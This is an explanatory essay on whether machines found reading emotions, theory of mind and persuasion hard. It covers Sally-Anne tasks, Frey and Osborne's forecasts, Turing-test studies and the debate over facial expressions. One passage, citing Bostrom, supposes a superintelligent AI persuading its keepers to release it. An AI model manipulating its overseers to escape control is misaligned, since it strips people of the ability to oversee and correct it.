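# Did reading emotions and understanding other minds turn out hard or easy for AI?

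## The abilities in question and how they are measured

Social perception means working out what other people feel, want or intend from their words, faces, voices and behaviour. People do it all day, mostly without effort. For decades, many forecasters expected machines to be slow to learn it, and slow to learn the things people use it for, such as negotiating and persuading. "Reading emotions and understanding other minds" covers several abilities, and a machine can have one without the others. Whether the forecasters were right therefore depends on which ability is considered and which of several meanings of "hard" is used.

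### One scene and three abilities

A manager tells a colleague that a deadline has moved forward by a week and asks whether that is all right. The colleague says "fine" in a flat voice.

Affect recognition is the part of social perception that assigns an emotion to a face, a voice or a text. In this scene it would have to produce a label such as "annoyed" or "disappointed". The word is mildly positive but the voice is not, so anyone working from a transcript would probably get it wrong. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) treats such clashes between what a speaker says and how they say it as a separate problem, and notes that human listeners also struggle with them.

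*Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes several forms the label can take. A common scheme has six categories: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The colleague's mood fits none of them very well. Another scheme rates each feeling on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (deactivated to activated). The colleague's flat "fine" would rate as unpleasant and low in arousal.

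A person's voice may sound a certain way only because they slept badly, so labelling the voice does not establish what they feel. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under its *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, software that detects an obvious expression counts as emotion recognition only if someone uses the detection to infer an emotion. Researchers dispute how far faces reveal emotions, and the European Commission's page for the act's *Recital 44* refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems.

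Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict behaviour from them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of watching a woman search through her purse and thinking that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and believes it is in there. Applied to the colleague, theory of mind would have to both explain and predict behaviour. Perhaps the colleague wants free evenings, believes the decision is already final, and intends to hide the annoyance. If so, the colleague will probably agree now and complain to someone else later.

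Explaining behaviour matters as well as predicting it. A program that had logged thousands of people flatly saying "fine" might predict the later complaint from the pattern alone, without being able to explain it. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) treats explaining why behaviour occurs as the main difference between theory of mind and pattern recognition. Cuzzolin also complains that researchers built and tested machine versions of theory of mind for years without formally defining it.

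Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. The colleague, for example, might come to sincerely accept the new deadline. No answer key exists for such a change, so researchers have to measure opinions or behaviour before and after a conversation, or compare people who had the conversation with people who did not. Persuasion does not strictly need the other two abilities. A printed leaflet can change minds without any access to a reader's mood or beliefs, and software with a large stock of facts and arguments could in principle do the same. Negotiation relies more on theory of mind, because a good offer depends on what the other side wants and thinks it can get.

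### Persuasion and manipulation

If the manager wants more than a flat "fine", they could explain that the client's launch date has moved, show the client's message, and offer to take another task off the colleague's list. This is persuasion by fair means, since the colleague can check the reasons and can still refuse. A manager who knows that the colleague dreads being disliked could instead say that the whole team will feel let down, when nobody on the team minds. This is manipulation, which means influencing people by deceiving them, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. It is also persuasion in the wide sense, because it works through talk.

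Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes it from rational persuasion and coercion, and groups most accounts of it into three kinds: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. Each account has trouble with ordinary cases. Nagging seems manipulative to many people, though it is neither hidden nor a trick. Graphic warnings about smoking work more on feelings than on reasoning, but they are not obviously manipulative. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter on these attempts, ends with the suspicion that no definition will work, and does not treat a combination of deception and coercion as a solution either.

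Lawyers still have to decide where persuasion becomes unlawful. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban applies only where the distortion goes beyond "lawful persuasion".

An experimenter who records how far opinions moved has measured persuasion, but still has to read the messages to find out whether any of it was manipulation. Many philosophical accounts require a manipulator who intends to manipulate, which makes them hard to apply to software. Defining manipulation in terms of deception, exploited weakness and bypassed judgement avoids having to decide first whether a program intends anything.

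### The false-belief task

The best-known test of theory of mind is a short story followed by a question. Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble?

The right answer is the basket. The story is a false-belief task, which tests whether someone can predict what a character will think or do when the character's belief differs from the facts. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner developed the first such task in 1983. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified it in 1985 into the Sally-Anne version, which Bloom and German (2000) call the standard one.

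The test is informative because Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by naming its location, without thinking about Sally. Because Anne moved it, a correct answer shows that the child treats Sally's belief, rather than the marble's actual location, as the cause of what she does. Leslie (2000) points out that the prediction also depends on a desire. Sally goes to the basket because she wants the marble and thinks it is there. Younger children tend to name the box. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children everywhere switch to the right answer, typically in the preschool years.

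A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the task requires the child to follow two characters and remember where things were, as well as use theory of mind. Researchers therefore add control questions about where the marble was at the start and where it is now. Debbie Zaitchik introduced a cleverer control in 1990, described in The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of an object in its original place, Anne moves the object, and the child has to say where the object will be in the picture. This story is about as difficult, but the child doesn't have to consider anyone's thoughts. A child who answers correctly about the photograph but not about Sally's belief probably has a specific difficulty with understanding minds.

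Psychologists make the task harder by nesting beliefs. The order of belief is the number of nested beliefs in a question, so "Ann thinks" is first order and "Ann thinks Ben thinks" is second order. The original Sally question is first order. For a second-order version, suppose that Sally, on her way back, sees Anne through the open door, moving the marble from the basket to the box, and that Anne does not notice her. The question is now where Anne thinks Sally will look. The correct answer is the basket, because Anne does not know that Sally was watching. *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game* uses the same plot with a toy, a wardrobe and two children named Maria and Gianni.

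Someone who answers "the box" to that question might be reporting where the marble is, or reporting what Sally believes and forgetting about Anne. A story with only two hiding places can't distinguish these errors. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* uses stories with three locations, so that a wrong answer indicates the order at which the child was reasoning.

Second-order beliefs, or beliefs about what someone else believes, are an ordinary part of life. A colleague who says "fine" to keep the peace relies on one, thinking that the manager thinks all is well. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists a related item, "hidden emotion", in a standard set of theory-of-mind tasks for children. In this task, a person feels one thing and shows another.

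All these questions test literal theory of mind, the ability to answer correctly when asked what another agent knows or believes. They do not test functional theory of mind, the ability to choose actions that fit what that agent knows or believes without being asked about it.

### The machines that take the tests

A large language model, or "model" for short, is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer and act. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe in *Understanding Large Language Models*, the model first learns from enormous amounts of internet text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. A reasoning model has had additional training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Many current models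 take in images and sound as well as text. Earlier systems typically learned one task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, from examples that people had labelled. A language model can try any test that fits into its input, so researchers could give it the Sally-Anne story.

### What a score tells

A score of 85 percent on a test of social perception means little without a human baseline, the score of human participants on the same test. The meaning of that baseline depends on who the participants were and how the researchers tested them. Paid volunteers hurrying through an online survey set a lower baseline than attentive people with time to think.

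The way people are tested can change how many models beat them. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 models the same non-social questions about pictures but varied how the people saw the pictures. Thirteen models beat people who had glimpsed each picture for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. Kang and colleagues also reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests using questions about pictures and found that about half gave no human score.

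A problem specific to emotion tests is deciding which answers are correct. Jing and Laban use two collections of recordings. In one, the sentences were scripted for a chosen emotion, and a correct answer matches that emotion. The other contains unscripted online monologues that people labelled afterwards without asking the speakers what they felt, so a correct answer matches the labellers' judgement.

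A score can also be misleading if the test was in the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of test items as contamination, as well as exact copies. The Sally-Anne story is an obvious candidate, since psychologists have published and discussed it for four decades. A model trained on it often enough could produce "the basket" from memory, without working out what Sally believes. Keller and Eisenmann report this concern about early theory-of-mind tests of language models.

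Writing new stories helps, though perhaps not for long. People quickly copy new tests into repositories and forums, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns, and later models may train on the copies. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, examined 47 public models on four general tests and found that contamination raised scores without changing which models came out ahead. If the same is true of social tests, a claim that one model beats another is fairly safe. Contamination is a bigger problem for claims that a model matches people, because the people did not have the answers in advance.

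### What "hard" can mean

In the simplest sense, an ability is hard for AI if machines reach it late in calendar time. Checking this requires a dated forecast and a record of when machines passed an agreed test.

An ability can also be hard relative to other abilities, meaning that machines reach it later than, say, translation or programming. Difficulty in this sense depends only on the order in which machines reach the abilities, not on the dates.

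Machines may also acquire the ability only partly or unreliably. They might read moods in typed English but miss them in speech, or do well on average but fail in unusual cases. How much that matters depends on the use. Software that misreads one distressed caller in fifty does well on average, but that error rate is a serious problem for a telephone helpline.

The same ability can be easy in one of these senses and hard in another. If a forecaster in 2000 expected machines to read moods by 2060, and a machine did it in 2025, then reading moods turned out easier than expected, judged by date. If machines had learned to write essays and computer programs several years earlier, reading moods still came late in the sequence. And if the machine reads typed messages well but takes the colleague's flat "fine" at face value, part of the ability remains hard.

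A forecast about jobs differs from a forecast about abilities, because a machine can have an ability without replacing anyone. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would cover software that listened to a meeting and told the manager that a colleague was annoyed, however accurate the software was. Jobs also combine many abilities, and clients may want a human to be responsible or simply present. Conversely, self-service tills took over work from cashiers without reading customers' moods. The number of therapists or negotiators still in work is therefore weak evidence about what machines can perceive.

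## What was forecast, and on what grounds

The best-known forecast that machines would be slow to acquire social abilities is in Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). They estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 American occupations, and put about 47 percent of US employment at high risk. They thought three "engineering bottlenecks" protected many of the other jobs: robots could not reliably find and handle irregular objects in cluttered places, nobody could say what makes an idea valuable clearly enough to program it, and computers lacked the social intelligence people use to negotiate, persuade or care for someone.

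### How Frey and Osborne made their estimate

They took their descriptions of jobs from O*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that draws on surveys of workers and occupational experts. Nine of its variables matched the bottlenecks, and four of those nine stood for social intelligence:

- social perceptiveness, or noticing how other people react and understanding why
- negotiation, or bringing people together and trying to settle their differences
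- persuasion, or getting people to change their minds or behaviour
- assisting and caring for others, which includes medical attention and emotional support

O*NET rates the level of each ability that an occupation needs. On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb is at the low end and open-heart surgery is at the high end.

Frey and Osborne then worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 of the occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt most sure about. For each one, they asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all the tasks of the job, given enough data. They labelled cost estimators and judicial law clerks as automatable, and marriage and family therapists, clergy, lawyers and chief executives as not automatable.

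A statistical program called a Gaussian process classifier learned from these 70 examples how the nine ratings related to the labels. It could give any occupation a score f, which the formula P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converted into a probability of automation. A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a high positive score gives a probability close to 1. The program could also learn combined effects, such as a rating that matters only when another is high.

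Recreational therapists had the lowest probability of automation, at 0.3 percent. The probability was 1.4 percent for marriage and family therapists, 6 percent for mediators and arbitrators, and 18 percent for public relations specialists. The average persuasion rating was 48 in occupations with a probability below 30 percent and 32 in those above 70 percent.

Frey and Osborne tested the program a hundred times by training it on half of their labels and having it predict the other half. It scored about 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This shows that the labels fitted the job ratings consistently, but not that they were right, because the same people supplied the labels for both training and testing. If everyone in the room wrongly believed that computers couldn't do therapy, the program would have learned that mistake and applied it to similar jobs, so the forecast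 depends on how good the reasons for the labels were.

### The reasons

Frey and Osborne wrote that recognising natural human emotion in real time was still challenging, and responding intelligently to it was even harder. They knew that researchers in affective computing were working on both problems, and cited Rosalind Picard, a pioneer of the field.

Frey and Osborne also argued that computers struggled with social tasks even when the whole exchange was typed. Their evidence was the Loebner Prize, an annual contest dating from 1990 in which a judge chats with a program and a person at the same time and has to say which is which. The programs kept failing, which Frey and Osborne attributed largely to a lack of common sense. People would have to supply that common sense to the machine, but they find it difficult to articulate. Copying a whole human brain into a computer might avoid the problem,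 but Frey and Osborne did not expect that to work within a decade or two either.

Frey and Osborne's argument about common sense looks weak even against an example in their own paper. They recount how the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, writing in 2004, found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules a driver follows when turning left across oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several cars to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne concluded that a program with enough data can find patterns that nobody has written down as rules, but they did not apply this lesson to common sense. Large language models later learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text, without anyone having to state it explicitly.

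Frey and Osborne predict early on that legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated and that persuading will not, but they give almost no argument specific to persuasion. Their reasons concern emotion and conversation, and these count against machine persuasion only if persuading someone requires reading their feelings or passing for human. A leaflet can persuade without doing either. Frey and Osborne also put telemarketers in the high-risk group, on the grounds that such jobs don't necessarily need much social intelligence, although a telemarketer's job is to persuade strangers.

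Frey and Osborne call it unlikely that computers will replace people in socially demanding jobs "over the next decade or two", which means by 2023 or 2033. But they list among their limitations that they avoid predicting how many years it will take to overcome any particular bottleneck, so the deadline is less firm than it first appears.

### Five claims to test separately

The forecast combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Frey and Osborne did not set them out as a list, but their reasoning implies the following:

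1. Machines will have trouble recognising natural emotion in real time.
2. Machines will find it harder to respond aptly to an emotion than to recognise it.
3. Machines will fail to hold a typed conversation that passes for human.
4. Machines will be poor at persuading and negotiating.
5. Machines will not replace people in jobs that depend on these abilities.

The claim about apt responses is about whether recognizing an emotion or responding well to it would come first, so it could be wrong even if both proved difficult. A program might write a kind and fitting reply without being able to name the sender's emotion correctly, since many replies suit several moods. The claim about jobs could be right even if all the others were wrong, because employers also have to consider wages, regulation and public acceptance, which Frey and Osborne left out of their estimate.

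The claim about typed conversation is the easiest to check, because it came with a test that was already more than sixty years old.

### What became of the Turing test

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and then decides which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often mistake this prediction for the pass mark.

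Turing was too optimistic about the date. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced ten of thirty judges that it was human. A writer who had once been a human witness at the Loebner Prize explained in The Paris Review that this was stranger than it sounded, because each of the ten had found the program more plausibly human than a real person. Epstein et al. (2022) wrote in *Toward the search for the perfect blade runner* that programs had made "relatively little progress" in 29 years of the Loebner Prize and that computers had not yet mastered human language. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year.

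The clearest evidence of what happened next comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), whose results first circulated in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which was the person. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time, about as often as they picked the person it was paired with.

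Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were not just guessing. ELIZA won 23 percent of its games. That makes Eugene Goostman's one-in-three success rate look less impressive, though the two sets of judges worked under different conditions.

Because five minutes is short, the researchers ran a second experiment with fifteen-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. The extra time did not help people identify the machine. GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games and LLaMa won 56 percent, while ELIZA dropped to 17 percent.

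Interrogators asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half the games, and about knowledge and reasoning in only 12 percent. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Interrogators did better when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick for making a model ignore its instructions. The models therefore did well at the kind of conversation that Frey and Osborne had expected them to fail at.

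Jones and Bergen had instructed the winning models to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When the instructions said only that the model was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, GPT-4.5 won 36 percent of its games and LLaMa 38 percent. Jones and Bergen argue that the result still stands, since every program needs instructions of some sort. That seems right for imitation, but working out what a stranger expects a human to sound like is itself social perception, and here people did it for the models. Bergen makes a similar point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where he suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what it would take to do so.

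The prompt may also explain how a machine could seem more human than a real person. Interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and to many people a slangy, diffident teenager doesn't sound like a machine. Nobody had told the human witnesses to act that way, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have done as well as the machine if someone had.

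In speech, however, listeners usually recognized the machines. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded volunteers talking to nine voice systems and played the recordings to 397 people, who decided whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. Listeners took the systems for human between 7 and 31 percent of the time. When the second speaker was a person, they answered "human" 87 percent of the time in English and 70 percent in Chinese.

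Li and colleagues also had people rate the recordings on 18 features. The systems came close to human level on logic and on remembering what the other speaker had said, but did worse than people on rhythm, stress, hesitation and the expression of emotion. The listeners made their judgements by September 2025, so newer voice systems might do better. Even so, machines could pass as human in text, which is simpler, while still sounding wrong aloud. Frey and Osborne had not made this distinction when they called text a simplified version of a social task.

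In other variants of the test, machines did not fully pass or the result was unclear. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that people asked to tell real online group discussions from model-written ones mistook the model's version for the real one in 39 percent of cases. Wellyanto and colleagues used ten years of private messages to build a system that imitated one of the researchers, then asked that researcher's friends and colleagues to tell the system from the real person. The friends picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed with another friend doing an impression of the researcher, it won 7 of 10. With so few rounds, both results could easily be luck.

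The claim Frey and Osborne made in *The Future of Employment* in 2013 had failed by 2025 for ordinary typed conversation between strangers. A forecaster who relied on the Loebner Prize would have had good reason to believe it for nine of those twelve years.

### Others who expected social skills to come late

Levy and Murnane had reached a similar conclusion nine years before Frey and Osborne. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), they named "complex communication", such as explaining things to people and persuading them, as work that humans would still do.

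Labour economists could also cite historical data. The Association for Talent Development, a body for workplace trainers, links Frey and Osborne's findings to those of the economist David Deming, who showed that jobs and wages had grown much faster since 1980 in occupations that call for social skills. One would expect this if computers were taking over other work and leaving people the work that needs social skills. But the data come from decades when computers could barely hold a conversation, so they are a weak guide to what happens once computers can.

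The World Economic Forum's *Robots are coming, but you still have the edge* (2017) reported the consultancy McKinsey's list of nine areas where people still beat robots. Three of them were identifying, responding to and displaying social and emotional states. McKinsey also estimated when machines would match human performance in each ability at work, and revised the estimates in 2023 after the arrival of ChatGPT. McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?* shows the approximate median dates from both sets of estimates.

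| Ability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing social and emotional states | 2037 | 2030 | 7 |
| Social and emotional output | 2048 | 2031 | 17 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 | 17 |
| Coordinating with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 | 10 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 | 20 |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 | 25 |
| Understanding natural language | 2055 | 2025 | 30 |

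In 2017 McKinsey expected machines to sense emotions before they reached human level in logical reasoning, creativity or understanding language. It expected social reasoning to come late, but still before language. By 2023 it expected every social ability in the table to come after logic, creativity and language. It now forecast social abilities sooner than it had in 2017, but later relative to the other abilities.

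The 2017 order was a little odd because it had machines reasoning about emotions as well as a person in 2050 but not understanding language properly until 2055, even though people express much of what they feel and want in words. The weakness of the 2023 order is that it puts social reasoning eight years after language understanding, when a model trained on human conversation might well acquire a good part of both together.

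McKinsey made larger revisions for outstanding performance. According to Deseret News, it forecast that AI would match the top quarter of people 20 to 25 years earlier than it had previously estimated in several abilities, including social and emotional reasoning and sensing. Forecasts that shift by two decades within six years are imprecise, so the new dates warrant as much caution as the old ones.

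### Those who expected social skills to come early

Fewer people forecast the opposite, and they were often vaguer about dates. Picard's *Affective Computing* (1997) argued for building machines that recognise and express emotion. It set out a research programme, so Picard evidently thought the goal was within reach, but it did not predict that emotion would be easier than other things.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among the abilities that could make a highly intelligent AI dangerous. It might, for instance, persuade its keepers to let it out. Bostrom was describing a machine far more capable than people, so his argument is consistent with Frey and Osborne's view that persuasion would be among the last abilities to arrive.

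In a post on 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and said this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023) reported it as a warning in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*.

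Altman's forecast contradicts Frey and Osborne's more directly than any other, because he expected AI to become highly persuasive early. His post gave no reasons and no date, and "superhuman" could mean better than most people, better than the best professionals, or beyond anything a person could do. AI systems have since beaten expert human persuaders in experiments, which would satisfy the first two readings for the tasks tested. Altman had an interest in people believing that AI would be powerful, and his record as a forecaster was mixed. A week before the post, *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) quoted him as saying that creativity had been easier for AI than people thought.

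Altman returned to the subject in a 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about it deliberately taking over.

### The order in which abilities arrived

Frey and Osborne gave every occupation a probability of automation, which provides a baseline for judging whether AI gained an ability late. They gave mathematicians 4.7 percent and developers of software applications 4.2 percent, which made both nearly as safe from automation as marriage and family therapists. They expected that after a first wave of automation, robots would gradually get better at handling objects, and that machines would move into work that needs creative or social intelligence only after that.

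Models passed the three-party Turing test, which uses typed conversation, in 2025. People still did practically all plumbing and car repairs then, although robots had been expected to do those jobs before AI mastered typed conversation.

Research mathematics came slightly later. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems meant to challenge professional mathematicians. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent on a revised version, QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* That same month OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Altman had described the same sequence on Conversations with Tyler in October 2025, saying that GPT-3 showed the first glimmer of passing something like the Turing test and GPT-5 the first glimmer of new science.

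AI is further behind on paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) managed 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

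By these dates, typed conversation came early, but the tests set very different standards. To pass the Turing test, a model has to seem as human as an undergraduate or online worker chosen more or less at random, whereas the hardest FrontierMath problems are beyond nearly everyone. Computers overtook the ordinary person at arithmetic many decades before they could chat. If the standard for mathematics is instead a leading researcher, the fair comparison for conversation is a leading negotiator or therapist.

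## Tests of reading emotion in text, faces and voices

To test whether a machine recognises emotions, a researcher needs to know what the person in the picture or recording felt. Nobody can observe that directly, so every test uses a substitute as its answer key. The substitute can be the emotion an actor set out to express or the label most observers chose, as in the recordings described earlier, or it can be the person's own account of what they felt.

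These answer keys can differ for the same few seconds of speech. An actor playing the colleague who says "fine" might be told to sound annoyed, so the correct answer would be "annoyed". Five strangers listening to the real colleague might settle on "tired". The colleague, who was hiding the annoyance from the manager, might also hide it from a researcher and report feeling all right.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on faces and emotion in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and found no objective way to establish what a person feels. Some people cannot put their feelings into words, and some are unaware of them. Bodily measures such as heart rate do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another. Every test's answer key therefore rests on somebody's judgement, and Barrett and colleagues argue that researchers are really measuring agreement when they report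 accuracy.

A machine with a high score may therefore be labelling faces the way people do, mistakes included. Models do copy such mistakes. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-4o judged competence from faces alone. It chose the face that fits the human stereotype in 88 percent of 600 trials, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A test scored by consensus would count those answers as correct.

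### The dispute over faces

Many people, including some who sell emotion-recognition software, assume that each of six emotions has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger, a wrinkled nose for disgust or a wide-eyed gasp for fear. Barrett and colleagues checked this assumption against two main requirements, reliability and specificity. For anger, reliability means that people scowl most of the time when they are angry, and specificity means that they rarely scowl when they are not.

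A meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols, covering 47 studies and 3,599 participants, measured how often people make the expected facial expression when they feel an emotion. The expected expression appeared in 19 percent of emotional episodes on average, and in no more than 25 percent for any single emotion. That is more than chance, but a program that recognized these expressions perfectly and used no other information would miss about four in five episodes.

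Most studies do not report how often a facial expression appears without the emotion it is supposed to show, so its specificity is largely unknown. The available evidence seems to count against the assumption that expressions reliably reveal emotions. The "Duchenne" smile, which wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes, is supposed to show real happiness, but people can produce it on purpose. Only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters in one study smiled this way, and 25 of 119 in another. Their smiling depended more on whether they were interacting with an audience than on how happy they said they were.

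Posed faces fit the assumption much better than spontaneous ones. When students in several countries were asked to show anger or surprise so that friends would understand, they made something close to the textbook face. Barrett and colleagues suggest that such poses reflect people's beliefs about expressions, which may not match what their faces do when they are angry.

Even professional actors vary their expressions for the same emotion when they have a detailed scene to work from. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed actors' photographs across 13 emotion categories and found moderately consistent expressions only for fear, happiness and surprise. Raters also read the photographs differently once they knew the scene. Barrett's favourite example, in *Context Reconsidered*, is a close-up of the tennis player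 Serena Williams, whose expression viewers read differently once they learn that she has just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

Other psychologists hold that evolution gave people a set of basic emotions with characteristic expressions. Some of them explain the variation in how people express an emotion by saying that people suppress their expressions, follow local rules about what to show, or have expressions that differ by region, much as accents do. Barrett and colleagues reply that the variation is too large for these factors to explain.

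Other defenders have changed the theory. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro drop the old assumption that an expression must be momentary and facial. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that an emotion can have evolved without its own facial expression. Jealousy and regret seem to have none, and pride and shame show in the body. Cowen and Keltner (2021) reject the search for one-to-one matches for six emotions. Using varied, naturalistic material, they find at least 25 kinds of emotional experience that have distinct causes and expressions and often blend together. Barrett and colleagues had already written that the evidence for these additional emotions has the same weaknesses.

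Neither side gives much support to software that labels a single picture of a face with one of six emotion words. Defenders of basic emotions now also rely on voice, posture and blends of emotions, and Barrett and colleagues think facial movements could be informative if one also knew the situation. A system has a better chance if its input also includes who is speaking, what has just happened and what the person said, which language models can at least take in.

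### Emotional-intelligence tests in writing

Written tests ask about fictional characters, who have no real feelings to check an answer against. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The test's makers took the correct answer, relief, from appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how someone judges an event, for instance as welcome or unwelcome. According to the theory, people feel relief when something unwelcome ends.

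This item is from one of the five tests used in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025). Two of the tests cover understanding what characters feel, and the other three cover handling emotions, one's own or someone else's. Schlegel and colleagues gave six models all five tests, ten times each, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for the people in the tests' original trials.

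The answer keys for handling emotions are more debatable than the one for Alfonso. In one question, a colleague you like tells you he is losing his job and starts to cry, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The five options include listening until he has calmed down and risking being late, cancelling the meeting to have a coffee with him, and saying that you may have time another day. Sensible people could disagree with the key, which comes from a theory of conflict management that specifies when it is best to accommodate, collaborate, compromise, compete or avoid. In another test, experts decided which action was best.

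The human average comes mainly from students in their early twenties and paid online workers, so it doesn't show how well emotionally gifted people would score. Two of the tests also ask people what they themselves would think or do. Someone who admits to brooding after criticism from their boss loses points, even if they know that brooding doesn't help. A model has no such habit to report and can pick whichever answer sounds healthiest, so part of the 25-point gap may come from people answering honestly.

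The models may also have seen the tests before, since the item lists are available online. Schlegel and colleagues did not rule this out directly, but they did collect relevant evidence. They gave ChatGPT-4 the correct answers to the questions it had missed and asked it to write new tests of the same kind, with new situations and its own answer keys. They adjusted the instructions until the questions had the right form. Then 467 people took both an original test and its model-written counterpart, without knowing that a model had written anything.

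The old and new tests were equally difficult, within the narrow margin the researchers had set. People's ratings of the two versions for clarity, realism and variety differed only slightly. A separate group of 434 people compared the situations in pairs and found that 12 percent of the new ones closely resembled an old one, so most of the new material was not a paraphrase. If ChatGPT-4 had marked the wrong answers as correct, people should have done much worse on its tests than on the originals, and they did not.

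Given these results, memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the score. By the start of 2025, models were better than the average test-taker at identifying what people typically feel in short written situations and what usually helps. The score does not show whether they would notice the same feelings in a long, messy conversation where nobody asks about them.

Frey and Osborne expected that responding well to an emotion would be harder than recognising it. In writing, good responses came early. Schlegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters compared answers to patients' questions in an online forum, some from physicians and some from ChatGPT-3.5, the version behind the chatbot's first release. They rated the chatbot's answers higher for both quality and empathy. Physicians replying to strangers online may not put much effort into warmth, which would make them easy to beat.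 The empathy ratings also measure how caring a reply sounds, and a reply can sound caring without helping. But striking the right tone is a large part of responding well, and a model from 2022 could already do it when, as the voice tests below suggest, machines were far from reliable at recognising emotion in a voice.

### Photographs of faces

Models identify emotions in posed faces nearly as well as in text. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* tested them on NimStim, a standard set of 672 photographs in which 43 actors pose eight expressions, including calm and neutral. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Experimental labelled well over 80 percent as the actors intended, which matched human performance overall. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse. The models did best on happy faces and worst on fear, which they often mistook for surprise.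 Both expressions involve raised eyebrows and wide eyes, and in everyday life people usually tell them apart by what the person is looking at, which a portrait against a plain background doesn't show.

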